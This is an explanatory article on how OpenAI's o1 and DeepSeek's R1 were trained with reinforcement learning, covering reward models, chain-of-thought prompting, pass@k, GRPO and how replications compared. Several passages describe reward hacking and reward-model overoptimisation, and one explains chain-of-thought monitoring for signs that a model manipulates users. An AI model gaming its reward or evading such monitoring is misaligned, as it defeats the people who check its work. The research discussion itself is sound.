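# OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1: what they showed about training reasoning with reinforcement learning, and how they were compared and replicated

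## What reasoning models built on before September 2024

A reasoning model is a language model that works through a problem in a long intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before it gives an answer. OpenAI presented the first prominent one, o1, in September 2024. It said it had trained o1 with reinforcement learning but kept the method secret. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which it said was on par with o1, and published both the trained parameters and a paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), on how it had made the model. OpenAI has since deprecated o1, and DeepSeek has moved on to V4, but people still debate whether R1 really matched o1, whether outsiders could repeat the training and, more fundamentally, what such training adds to a model that can already write plausible text. Most of the techniques DeepSeek used had been published by February 2024.

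### From predicting text to chasing a score

Developers first pretrain a language model on trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), training it to predict the next one. The resulting base model holds a great deal of knowledge, but *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) points out that pretraining fits it to continue text, not to follow instructions. Given an exam question, a base model may well produce another exam question. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) reduces this problem by training the model to imitate good responses that developers have collected for a range of instructions.

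Reinforcement learning (RL) requires only a score for each answer, whereas imitation requires somebody to supply examples. The model produces answers, a judge of some kind scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make higher-scoring answers more likely. In RL from human feedback, the method behind chatbots such as GPT-4, the score comes indirectly from people. Annotators compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second network (the reward model) to predict which answer people prefer. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point.

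The weakness is that the reward model only approximates what people want, and training pushes towards its mistakes as readily as towards its insights. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect. Because human labels are expensive, they let a large reward model stand in for the human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, from which they trained smaller reward models, and they then optimised language models against the small ones while tracking the large one's verdict. The small model's score kept climbing. The large model's score rose at first and then fell. For RL the curve fitted the form

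R(d) = d (α − β log d)

where R is the true score and d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's outputs have moved from where they began. The α term describes the early gain, and β how fast exploitation eats into it. More comparison data softened the decline, but the penalty for drifting did little more than stop the training earlier. The "true" judge in this experiment was itself a network, so the numbers need not carry over to real people, though the shape has turned up elsewhere. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) cites the same rise and fall in methods that train on preferences directly, with no separate reward model.

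Some tasks can be scored without a learned reward model. A short program can compare a model's answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer, or run the model's code on test cases. This kind of score is called a verifiable reward. Because the program has no learned parameters, it has none of the blind spots that come with them. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek says it did not use learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had found them prone to reward hacking, where a model raises its score without doing the task any better.

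A rule is harder to exploit, but it can still reward flawed work. Code can pass a small set of tests and fail on other inputs, and a right answer can follow from wrong reasoning. Rules also cover a narrow range of work, because tasks such as writing a letter of condolence have no answer key.

### Chains of thought

Nearly all the text a reasoning model writes comes before its final answer, and a check on that answer doesn't judge it. The idea that this earlier text matters goes back to a finding about prompts. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave a model a problem about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. When the example in the prompt showed only a question and its answer, the model replied 27. When the example spelled out its steps, the same model, without retraining, wrote that 23 − 20 = 3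 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered correctly. On GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, eight such examples more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT and PaLM models. Models well below about 100 billion parameters gained nothing and produced fluent but illogical steps.

Wei and colleagues ran two control experiments that bear on why chain-of-thought prompting works. In the first, models wrote a row of dots in place of the reasoning, which gave them extra computation but no content, and accuracy stayed near the baseline. In the second, models wrote the reasoning after the answer, which did not help either. Evidently, both the content of the steps and their place before the answer mattered. The group also read 50 chains of thought that had ended in a correct answer and found sound logic in all but two. For word problems, then, a correct answer was decent evidence of correct reasoning,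 which is roughly the assumption behind rewarding only the answer.

### Three ways to count a right answer

Language models usually pick each token partly at random, so the same model can solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. For example, it might solve a problem in three of eight attempts.

Pass@1 is the average accuracy of a single answer, here 3/8 or 37.5%. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k answers is right. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, estimate it from n attempts of which c are correct:

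pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Of the 28 possible pairs among the eight attempts, 10 contain two wrong answers, so pass@2 is 18/28, about 64%. Pass@4 is about 93%, and from six attempts upwards it is 100%, because only five of the answers are wrong. Chen and colleagues show that the simpler formula 1 − (5/8)^k is biased; it gives 61% for two attempts and 85% for four.

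Cons@k is the accuracy of the most common answer among k samples, so it also depends on whether the wrong answers agree. If three of eight samples are correct, the problem counts as solved when the five wrong answers are all different, but not when four of them are the same.

A high pass@k means that a model's k attempts often include a correct answer, but that answer still has to be identified. One of Chen and colleagues' models solved 37.7% of a set of programming problems with a single attempt, 77.5% when unit tests could select from 100 attempts, and 44.5% when the selection was based on the model's own confidence. Majority voting needs no answer key, so it can be used in practice. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, reasoned that correct solutions tend to agree with one another while mistakes vary. They raised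 the score of Google's PaLM on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4% by voting over 40 samples. Generating 40 answers per question instead of one uses more test-time compute, the computation a model uses while answering, so comparing one model's cons@k score with another's pass@1 score is not very informative.

### Earlier attempts to train reasoning

Prompting draws out reasoning a model can already do, and the next step was to train on that reasoning. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) had GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, answer questions with reasoning, kept the solutions that reached the right answer, fine-tuned the original model on them, and repeated the process with the improved model. When the model got a question wrong, they gave it the answer as a hint, asked for reasoning that led there, and trained on that reasoning as if there had been no hint. On a multiple-choice test of common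 sense, accuracy rose from 36.6% with prompting alone to 72.5%, close to the 73.0% of a fine-tuned model 30 times larger. On GSM8K it reached only 10.7%. Zelikman and colleagues note that keeping only solutions with right answers approximates RL with a reward of one or zero, which makes STaR similar to DeepSeek's later method. STaR failed with the older, smaller GPT-2 even on arithmetic, because the model produced too few correct solutions to learn from. The filter also keeps a fifth of random guesses when questions have five answer choices.

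In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI trained a reward model to score each step of a solution. They paid people to mark the steps of model-written solutions as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first mistake, and collected about 800,000 labels. They compared the resulting model with one trained only on final answers by having each pick the best of many solutions to problems from MATH, a set of competition questions. The step-level model's picks were right 78.2% of the time, while the answer-level model did only slightly better than a majority vote. The two models had learned from different data, but the step-level model kept its advantage in a smaller experiment that removed this difference. Lightman and colleagues did not use RL to train the model that wrote the solutions. RL tests a reward model much more severely than picking from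 a fixed set of solutions does, and a step-level reward model is still a learned network. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that models trained directly against one can exploit its systematic errors, and *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes step-level reward models as bringing back the gameability that rule-based checks had removed.

DeepSeek's own forerunner to R1 was *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, February 2024). Shao and colleagues took a 7-billion-parameter model that they had already pretrained on mathematical web pages and fine-tuned on worked solutions, and added RL on about 144,000 questions. The usual algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains an extra network, often as large as the model itself, to estimate the expected score. They replaced this algorithm with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which needs no such network. GRPO samples a group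 of answers to the same question, 64 in this case, and compares each answer's score with the group's average. Accuracy on MATH rose from 46.8% to 51.7%, and scores also improved on a Chinese test whose questions were absent from the RL stage. R1 later used GRPO too, but in *DeepSeekMath* the reward still came from a learned model and answers were limited to 1,024 tokens, far too short for the chains of thought that made o1 and R1 known.

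In that paper, RL raised the accuracy of the majority answer but left pass@k unchanged. The trained model gave correct answers more reliably but did not solve more problems within k attempts. Shao and colleagues concluded that RL had made the model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce, and had not improved its "fundamental capabilities". They suspected that this was due to their set-up, which reused questions from the fine-tuning stage and sampled answers in the simplest way. When o1 appeared, it was still unclear whether longer training with better rewards would change the result.

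### The tests

Six tests recur in the comparisons between o1, R1 and their imitators.

| Test | Content | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| AIME | American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students; two papers a year with 15 questions each, so 30 in all | Match with a whole number from 0 to 999 |
| MATH-500 | 500 competition problems from the MATH test set | Match with the known answer |
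| GPQA Diamond | 198 graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, hard to answer by searching the web | Choice among four options |
| Codeforces | Programming contests on a public website | A rating like those in chess, estimated from how the model would have fared against human entrants |
| LiveCodeBench | Recent programming-contest problems, each with its date | Hidden test cases |
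| SWE-bench Verified | 500 real bug reports and requests from Python projects, screened by people | The project's own tests, run on the model's change to the code |

AIME has so few questions that each is worth 3.3 percentage points, and a gap of three or four points between two models can come down to a single problem. A question on GPQA Diamond is worth half a point. Test problems can also leak into training data. Lightman and colleagues held back the 500 problems of MATH-500 at random for their own evaluation, and they warned even then that people discuss MATH problems online, where pretraining can pick them up. LiveCodeBench addresses this by dating its problems, so an evaluator can restrict the test to those newer than a model's training data.

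### Open weights and open source

Whether outsiders can check a developer's scores, or its account of the training, depends on what it releases. A model has open weights if anyone can download its trained parameters, run them and train them further. It is open source, in the strict sense, if the developer also publishes the training code and either the data or enough information about it for others to build something equivalent. Many researchers don't distinguish between the two terms. For example, Shao and colleagues list Mistral 7B among open-source models, although its developer never published the training data.

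OpenAI released neither weights nor code for o1, so outsiders could study it only through its answers. DeepSeek published R1's weights and described its training method, but withheld the training data and code. Anyone with enough hardware could therefore test R1's scores, but researchers who wanted to test DeepSeek's account of how R1 achieved them had to assemble the data and write the code themselves.

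## What OpenAI disclosed about o1 in late 2024, and how others tried to explain it

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview to ChatGPT users and a limited group of developers. OpenAI's announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), dealt mostly with o1, a stronger version that customers could not yet use, and included only a few sentences on training. OpenAI wrote that a large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm had taught the model to use its chain of thought productively, and that the process was "highly data-efficient". It said the model had learned to correct its mistakes, split difficult steps into simpler ones and change approach when stuck. Outsiders had to work out the rest from the scores, two small plots, eight sample chains of thought and what OpenAI's staff said in talks and interviews.

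### The scores

OpenAI gave most prominence to AIME. On the 2024 exams, GPT-4o, its general-purpose model at the time, solved 12% of the problems, while o1 solved 74% with one answer per problem. A majority vote over 64 answers raised o1's score to 83%, and re-ranking 1,000 answers with a learned scoring function raised it to 93%. The post opens by claiming that o1 places among the top 500 students in the United States. That claim is based on the 93% score, which is 13.9 problems out of 15 with 1,000 answers per problem, whereas o1 averaged 11.1 with one answer per problem.

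| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, one answer | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% |
| AIME 2024, majority of 64 | 13.4% | 56.7% | 83.3% |
| MATH, one answer | 60.3% | 85.5% | 94.8% |
| GPQA Diamond, one answer | 50.6% | 73.3% | 77.3% |
| GPQA Diamond, majority of 64 | 56.1% | 78.3% | 78.0% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects) | 88.0% | 92.3% | 90.8% |
| Codeforces rating | 808 | 1,258 | 1,673 |

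These figures come from the post's appendix, which lists GPT-4o at 9.3% on AIME rather than the 12% given in the main text. OpenAI did not explain the difference, which is too small to affect the comparison with o1.

OpenAI recruited experts with doctorates to answer the GPQA Diamond questions, and o1 scored higher than they did. OpenAI added that this did not make o1 more capable than a PhD in all respects. The gain over GPT-4o varied by subject. Accuracy rose from 59.5% to 92.8% in physics and from 40.2% to 64.7% in chemistry, but only from 61.6% to 69.2% in biology. Compared with o1-preview, o1 scored 30 points higher on AIME and four points higher on GPQA Diamond, but a point and a half lower on MMLU. When OpenAI asked people to compare anonymised answers, the evaluators preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o by a wide margin for data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not for some writing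 tasks. One would expect roughly this pattern if most of the reward came from problems with checkable answers, though OpenAI did not say that it did. ARC Prize, which runs a contest built on abstract reasoning puzzles, tested o1 on them and found only modest scores.

### The two plots

The post's two scatter plots have the same vertical axis, o1's pass@1 accuracy on AIME. In one of them the horizontal axis is the compute OpenAI spent on RL training, and in the other it is the compute the model spent on answering. Both horizontal axes are logarithmic, and on both the dots climb in something close to a straight line, as the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge observed. A straight line on such an axis means

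accuracy ≈ a + b log C

where C is compute, a sets the starting level and b the slope. Each doubling of compute then adds the same number of points. Suppose, for illustration, that a tenfold increase adds 20 points: going from 40% to 80% would take a hundred times the compute. The line also has to flatten somewhere, since accuracy can't pass 100%.

The training plot was more surprising to people who knew the earlier work. When Gao and colleagues trained against a learned reward model, true quality rose and then fell. In OpenAI's plot, accuracy on real examination problems was still rising at the largest amount of training shown, so whatever reward OpenAI used, a lot of optimisation against it had not yet caused a similar decline.

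OpenAI put no amounts of compute on the horizontal axes, so readers could not tell how much compute the RL had used, how that compared with pretraining, or how much more it would take at answering time to gain another ten points. Both plots use a single test with very few questions. OpenAI also did not explain how it had varied the compute used for answering. It might have let the model write for longer, had it try several continuations at once, or sorted ordinary answers by length afterwards. A note on the evaluations mentions a "maximal test-time compute setting", which suggests that OpenAI had some way to set the amount.

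### The programming olympiad

OpenAI also trained o1 further with RL on hard programming problems and entered the resulting model, o1-ioi, live in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI). The contest gives secondary-school students six programming problems, divided into subtasks, for a total of 600 points. Under the same conditions as the students, o1-ioi had ten hours to solve the problems and could make up to 50 submissions for each. It scored 213 points, which put it in the 49th percentile.

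The model wrote far more programs than it could submit, so most of the engineering effort was spent on choosing among them. OpenAI described the procedure five months later in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025). The system treated each subtask as a separate problem and sampled 10,000 programs for it. The model then wrote generators for random test inputs and checkers to validate them, and the system kept 256 inputs that at least three quarters of the checkers accepted. It grouped programs that gave identical outputs on all 256. It scored each group with a learned scoring function and subtracted points for errors on the generated tests, failures on the public tests, and each previous submission from the group. OpenAI had tuned the weights of these penalties on problems from earlier olympiads. Starting with the hardest subtask, the system submitted the best program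 from the highest-scoring group, then moved on to the next subtask, skipping any that already had full marks.

OpenAI calculated that 50 submissions picked at random would have scored 156 points on average. Allowing 10,000 submissions per problem, with no selection, would have raised the score to 362.14, just above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. The difference resembles the one between pass@1 and pass@k. The model had written enough correct programs for a gold medal, but the selection procedure recovered only 57 of the 206 points between random choice and submitting everything. The higher score relies on the olympiad's judge to identify the correct programs, so it measures the best of what the model generated rather than what the system could have achieved in the contest.

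On simulated Codeforces contests, the same model had a rating of 1,807. Discarding every program that failed the public tests raised the rating to 2,092, and the full procedure raised it to 2,214, so this simple filter accounted for about 70% of the improvement.

In the same paper OpenAI reported that its next model, o3, did better without the hand-designed strategies. An early version of o3 reached a rating of 2,724 on Codeforces. A later one scored 395.64 on the 2024 olympiad problems with 50 submissions each. OpenAI sampled about 1,000 answers per problem, without dividing it into subtasks, and submitted the 50 on which the model had spent the most compute. o3 also carried out some of the old procedure in its chain of thought. When a solution was hard to check, it often wrote a second, simple but slow program, ran both on small inputs and compared the results. OpenAI concluded that large-scale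 RL had made the hand-designed strategies unnecessary. The comparison doesn't fully support that conclusion, because o3 had much more training compute than o1 and OpenAI gave no score for o3 combined with the old selection procedure. It does show that a model can learn checking habits that engineers had previously built around it.

### What OpenAI kept back

The September post doesn't disclose the RL algorithm, what the model was rewarded for, the problems it was trained on or its size. The system card that OpenAI published with the post mainly reports on safety tests. In *Scaling of Search and Learning*, a long attempt to reconstruct the method, Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2024) took from both documents that performance kept improving with more RL and with more compute when answering. OpenAI added in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* that it had trained o1 to write and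 run code while working on a problem.

OpenAI also hid the chain of thought. Users of o1-preview saw a model-written summary, although they paid for the hidden text at the full rate of $60 per million tokens. OpenAI showed the chain of thought only in the post's eight examples. In one, the model has to decode a cipher, given a single worked example in which "oyfjdnisdr" stands for "Think". It counts letters, considers and drops anagrams and substitutions, and eventually notices that the alphabet positions of each pair of letters average to the position of one letter in the answer (o is 15 and y is 25, which gives 20, or T). *O1 Replication Journey* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2024) counted 8,915 tokens in the cipher example and 18,751 in a mathematical one, compared with 510 in one about safety.

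OpenAI's main reason for hiding o1's chain of thought was monitoring. If the chain is legible and reflects how the model reaches its answer, developers could read it for signs that, for instance, the model is manipulating the user. OpenAI argued that this works only if the model can write freely, so developers must not train the chain to comply with policy or please readers. A chain without that training may contain things a company doesn't want to show customers. OpenAI also cited user experience and competitive advantage, and it acknowledged that the decision had disadvantages.

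The monitoring argument is a reason to leave the chain of thought unaltered and perhaps to hide it from users. Competitive advantage explains much better why OpenAI also withheld it from researchers, because anyone who can read the chains can train another model to imitate them. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, reported that OpenAI was sending warnings to users who tried to extract the text. There is also some tension within the post, because in the safety section OpenAI attributes part of o1-preview's resistance to harmful requests to having taught the model its safety rules and how to reason about them in the chain of thought. That is compatible with leaving the chain unaltered only if OpenAI taught the rules without rewarding or penalising what the model wrote about them, and OpenAI doesn't explain in the post how it taught them.

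### Three explanations

In their late 2024 lecture *Speculations on Test-Time Scaling*, Rush and Ritter combined the published clues about o1 with what they had heard from experts and on social media. They assumed that o1 was a single language model, that it had learned its reasoning habits instead of copying them from expert examples, and that the training signal came from problems a program could check. Several methods fit these assumptions, and most of the debate that autumn was about whether o1 used tree search, step-level rewards, or just RL on final answers.

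Tree search had the most impressive history. DeepMind's AlphaGo and AlphaZero had beaten the best players of Go by combining a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search, and a language model can in principle use the same procedure, with reasoning steps in place of moves. The program walks down the tree of steps it has already tried, samples perhaps five possible next steps, picks one and lets the model finish the solution from there. It then checks the answer and passes the result back up, so that every step along the path has a count of visits N and of successes w. On the next pass it chooses the step with the highest value of

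w/N + α √(ln N_parent / N)

where N_parent is the number of visits to the preceding step and α is a constant. The first term favours steps that have worked, and the second favours steps that the program has rarely tried. More passes use more compute and usually find better solutions, which would explain the test-time plot. Zeng and colleagues put search at the centre of their reconstruction, both for producing training data and for answering questions. They warned that it could also backfire: the further a search goes, the more often the reward model has to judge text unlike anything in its training, and accuracy may fall.

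Rush and Ritter noted that tree search is complicated and that keeping many unfinished solutions open takes a lot of computing resources. Comments from OpenAI were also evidence against tree search as an explanation of o1. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, Brown, who had previously built poker programs, described Monte Carlo tree search as a form of reasoning that suits Go but fails in poker. He liked that o1's way of spending extra time worked across many subjects.

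The second explanation was that OpenAI had rewarded o1 for each step of its reasoning. Lambert proposed a version of this shortly after the release, in Interconnects' *Reverse engineering OpenAI’s o1*. Lambert suggested that OpenAI had trained o1 with a reward for the final answer and step-level scores like those Lightman and colleagues had developed at OpenAI in 2023. When answering, the model would write several candidates for the next step, score them itself and continue from the best. Lambert's evidence was indirect. o1-preview cost nearly as much per token as Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's largest model, yet Lambert thought o1 was no bigger than GPT-4o, and so inferred that the price covered something users didn't see. Lambert also doubted that ordinary generation could produce a test-time plot with a logarithmic axis, or that an ordinary language model could recover from its own errors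 without a score to guide it. The argument from price is weak, since a company with no competitors can charge almost whatever it likes. The argument about recovering from errors was reasonable, given how language models had behaved until then.

In December Lambert argued the opposite case in Interconnects' *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP*. In this third account, o1 is one model that writes one long chain of thought, and OpenAI trained it with a great deal of RL on problems with checkable answers. It searches only during training, when it tries different approaches and the reward reinforces those that work. Lambert now also had an explanation for the test-time plot, which was that OpenAI could have sampled many answers to each problem, sorted them by length and plotted the accuracy of each group. Every group would need a similar mix of problems, because hard problems tend to get long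 answers. Lambert's team had seen something like o1's behaviour when they trained Tülu 3 with rewards for correct final answers. When they left the training running for longer than was useful, the model began to write phrases such as "wait, let me check that". Lambert still thought that OpenAI used other language models to find the error in some failed solutions and suggest how to continue.

Public statements by OpenAI's researchers fit this third account best. In the talk *Learning to Reason with LLMs* on 3 October 2024, OpenAI's Giambattista Parascandolo recalled experiments from 2021 in which asking GPT-3 to think step by step improved its answers, but not reliably and not for long. People rarely write down their inner monologue, so the model had little to imitate, and the team used RL to have it develop its own. His colleague Ahmed El-Kishky said that error correction and switching between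 strategies emerged during RL. Lightman, who had earlier worked on step-level rewards, told Sequoia Capital that he was convinced when a model trained with the new method beat all of the team's purpose-built mathematics systems and sometimes identified its own errors and backtracked in its chains of thought. He had doubted that a model that writes one token after another would ever backtrack in this way.

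None of these remarks rules out step-level rewards during training, and the people who made them worked for a company that was guarding its method. Later evidence supports the remarks, however. OpenAI reported that o3 needed no hand-built strategy, and DeepSeek got R1 to work with rewards for final answers after its trials of search and step-level rewards had failed. Lambert's later textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes reasoning models in general as the product of large amounts of RL with verifiable rewards. OpenAI has not said what o1's reward was.

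### The first imitations

Qin and colleagues, most of them at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, published their first report less than four weeks after o1's release. They noticed that in OpenAI's eight examples, words such as "wait" and "alternatively" often came before a change of direction. From this they inferred that a model should learn from complete explorations, including wrong turns, and not just from clean solutions. They called this "journey learning". It is close to a fourth possibility on Rush and Ritter's list, in which developers turn a search tree into a single text and train the model on it.

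To produce such texts, they had a 7-billion-parameter model build a tree of reasoning steps for each problem. A tree with three options at each of ten steps would have 59,049 entries in its last level alone, so they used OpenAI's o1-mini, a smaller relative of o1, to judge each step and prune the wrong ones. They then followed a path through the tree that ran into some dead ends before reaching the answer, and wrote it out with the reasons the dead ends were wrong. Models trained on these drafts did poorly, but the results improved after GPT-4o rewrote the drafts into smoother prose.

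They ended up with 327 examples. Fine-tuning on these raised one version of the 7-billion-parameter model from 37.2% to 47.0% on MATH-500, while fine-tuning on 327 direct solutions from the same trees raised it only to 38.6%. For a second version, the advantage over direct solutions was similar, at 8.0 points. Further training on pairs of right and wrong answers added at most 1.2 points. Qin and colleagues believed they had decoded the most crucial component of o1's technology, but a model that scored 47% is weak evidence for that when o1-preview scored 85.5%. The experiment suggests that a small model benefits from seeing mistakes and their correction, although GPT-4o's rewriting may account for some of the gain. They used no RL, so the experiment has little bearing on how OpenAI trained o1.

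In November the group took a shorter route. In *O1 Replication Journey*, the second report in the series, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2024) prompted OpenAI's models to write out long solutions, then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-72B, an open-weight mathematics model from Alibaba, on tens of thousands of them. The fine-tuned model solved 13 of 30 AIME problems, compared with 12 for o1-preview in the same test and 21 for the smaller o1-mini. A one-problem lead is too small to support the claim of "surpassing" o1-preview in the report's title, and OpenAI's own average for o1-preview was 44.6%, or 13.4 problems. Still, a university group had matched o1-preview on AIME with ordinary fine-tuning alone.

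Huang and colleagues saw their result as a warning. They suspected that other groups were copying o1's outputs without saying so, and argued that a model made this way would never surpass the one it copied. They also trained a general-purpose model on about 10,000 of the mathematical solutions, half of them translated into Chinese, to see what carried over to other tasks. Experts rated its answers to planning questions more highly after the training, and it was slightly less likely to accept false claims in a question. It did no better on factual questions, where its answers sometimes included made-up results from searches it had not run. Its score on one of three safety tests fell from 92% to 86.5%.

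To encourage openness, the group scored seven imitations of o1 out of 100 for transparency. It gave its own two reports 79 and 76, and the best of the others 33. The group was hardly a neutral judge, and it acknowledged in a footnote that, because of OpenAI's terms of use, it would not fully disclose how it had copied OpenAI's models.

Two Chinese companies released their own reasoning models in November 2024. DeepSeek opened R1-Lite-Preview to the public on its website on 20 November, and Alibaba's Qwen team released QwQ-32B-Preview a week later. The table lists their scores alongside those of the other models.

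| Model | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 44.6% | 85.5% | 73.3% |
| o1 | 74.4% | 94.8% | 77.3% |
| 72-billion-parameter model of Huang and colleagues | 43.3% | 87.2% | not reported |
| DeepSeek-R1-Lite-Preview | 52.5% | 91.6% | below o1-preview |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 50.0% | 90.6% | 65.2% |

Each developer ran its own tests, so differences of a few points mean little. Both new models scored higher than o1-preview in competition mathematics but lower in graduate-level science, and both scored well below o1 on AIME.

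QwQ had 32.5 billion parameters, as The Decoder's *Alibaba's QwQ model takes on OpenAI o1 with enhanced reasoning capabilities* reported, and anyone could download it under a permissive licence. Willison (2024), in *QwQ*, remarked on the announcement's flowery language, in which the model's understanding blossoms "like a flower opening to the sun". The Qwen team acknowledged that the model sometimes reasoned in circles and never reached an answer, as Data Phoenix noted. An outside test, *ProBench* (2025), supported the claim that the training had helped. Researchers gave nine models programming contest problems published between July and December 2024, submitted the models' programs to the contest websites and recorded the verdicts. QwQ came first with a score of 20.93, followed by DeepSeek-V3, a far larger general-purpose model, with 16.38.

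DeepSeek (2024) claimed that R1-Lite-Preview matched o1-preview on AIME and MATH. Unlike OpenAI, it let users read the whole chain of thought. In the forum post *DeepSeek beats o1-preview on math, ties on coding; will release weights*, a user who tried the model on school competition problems also found that the two performed equally well. DeepSeek reported Codeforces ratings of 1,450 for its model and 1,428 for o1-preview. OpenAI had reported 1,258 for o1-preview, so ratings for the same model can differ by 170 points depending on who runs the test.

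DeepSeek also published a test-time plot, this time with numbers on the horizontal axis. According to *Reasoning Revealed*, a news report on the release, the model solved 21% of AIME problems when it used fewer than 1,000 tokens and 66.7% when it used more than 100,000. A second developer had now seen accuracy rise with the length of the reasoning, and outsiders could see that it took roughly a hundred times as many tokens to get about three times as many correct answers. DeepSeek did not explain how it had trained the model. Huang and colleagues gave it 20 points in their transparency ranking, all for how it reported its evaluation and none for data, method or released materials. DeepSeek had promised to release open models soon, and R1 followed in January 2025.

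## How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with reinforcement learning alone

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model meant for people to use, and R1-Zero, the experiment behind it. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by applying RL directly to a base model, without first doing SFT on worked solutions. This was a fairly direct test of the simplest explanation of o1, that a model learns to check its work and change course because doing so leads to more correct answers.

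DeepSeek has published two accounts of the training. The preprint released with the models was short and gave few settings. A much longer version from January 2026 adds the settings, a breakdown of the training questions, and measurements of how the model changed during training. It also reports a higher AIME 2024 score for R1-Zero, 77.9% instead of 71.0%.

### The base model and the rewards

DeepSeek started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, which it had pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The model has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek skipped the usual supervised fine-tuning because it suspected that human solutions would limit the model. People who write out a solution often omit the points where they checked a result or abandoned an approach, so a model that imitates them has little chance to learn either habit.

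DeepSeek had first tried smaller base models, with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters. RL brought no meaningful improvement on AIME, and the models' answers became repetitive as they grew longer. Gains appeared only with models of 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters, and DeepSeek advises others to start with a large model. But the base model's training data evidently matters as well as its size. In another DeepSeek experiment, Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model that Alibaba had specialised in mathematics, solved 22.3% of AIME 2024 problems after about 10,000 RL updates, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own fine-tuned version.

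The training questions all had answers that a program could check. DeepSeek lists 26,000 mathematics problems, 17,000 programming-contest problems, 8,000 bugs to fix, 22,000 multiple-choice questions in science and 15,000 logic puzzles. It left out mathematical proofs because it had no dependable way to mark them. A mathematical answer earned 1 if it matched the known result and 0 otherwise, and programs had to pass test cases. Like STaR's filter, these checks could reward lucky guesses. The science questions offered four to eight options, so a blind guess would earn the reward at least an eighth of the time.

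DeepSeek placed every question in the same short template, with instructions to reason first, then answer, and to put each part between its own pair of tags. The template contained no advice on how to reason because DeepSeek wanted to see what the model would develop by itself. A second rule rewarded the model for using the tags correctly, with the same weight as the reward for accuracy. Wang and colleagues note that R1-Zero's training used only these two kinds of rules. Neither depended on what the model wrote between the reasoning tags, and as a result R1-Zero often mixed Chinese and English in its chains of thought.

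### One training step

The training algorithm was GRPO, which DeepSeek had introduced a year earlier for its mathematics model. For each question q, the model writes a group of G answers, o_1 to o_G. DeepSeek set G to 16. The rules give every answer a reward r_i, and GRPO converts the rewards into advantages by comparing each answer with the rest of its group:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

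Here mean is the group's average reward and std is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards are spread. In a group of four answers that all use the tags properly, only accuracy separates them. If one is right, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is 0.433, so the right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. The update makes the right answer more likely and the wrong ones somewhat less likely. If three are right, each right answer has +0.58 and the wrong one has −1.73. The rarer outcome always has the advantage further from zero, and in a group of 16, a single right answer would have +3.87.

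If all four answers are right, every reward equals the mean, so the advantages are all zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The same happens if all four are wrong, which is a more serious obstacle early in training. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will produce at least one right answer in only 15% of groups of 16. If it solves the problem 15.6% of the time, the base model's average on AIME, that rises to 93%. This partly explains why RL did so little for DeepSeek's smaller models, and why STaR had failed with GPT-2.

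With the advantages in hand, training adjusts the model to increase the following quantity:

J(θ) = E[ (1/G) Σ_i { min( ρ_i A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i ) − β D_KL } ]

ρ_i = π_θ(o_i | q) / π_old(o_i | q)

θ stands for the model's parameters, E is the average over questions and sampled answers, and Σ_i is the sum over the G answers in a group. π_θ(o_i | q) is the probability that the current model gives answer o_i to question q, and π_old(o_i | q) is the same probability for the version of the model that generated the answer. Their ratio, ρ_i, therefore starts at 1 and reaches 1.5 when the answer has become 50% more likely. Without the clip and the last term, training would simply raise ρ_i where the advantage is positive and lower it where the advantage is negative.

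The two versions of the model differ because DeepSeek made several updates from each round of generated answers. In each round, it generated 8,192 answers, 16 for each of 512 questions, divided them at random into 16 batches of 512, and made one update with each batch. By the last batch, the model had already changed 15 times since generating the answers. The clip limits how much the model can change based on these older answers by replacing any ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest end of that range.

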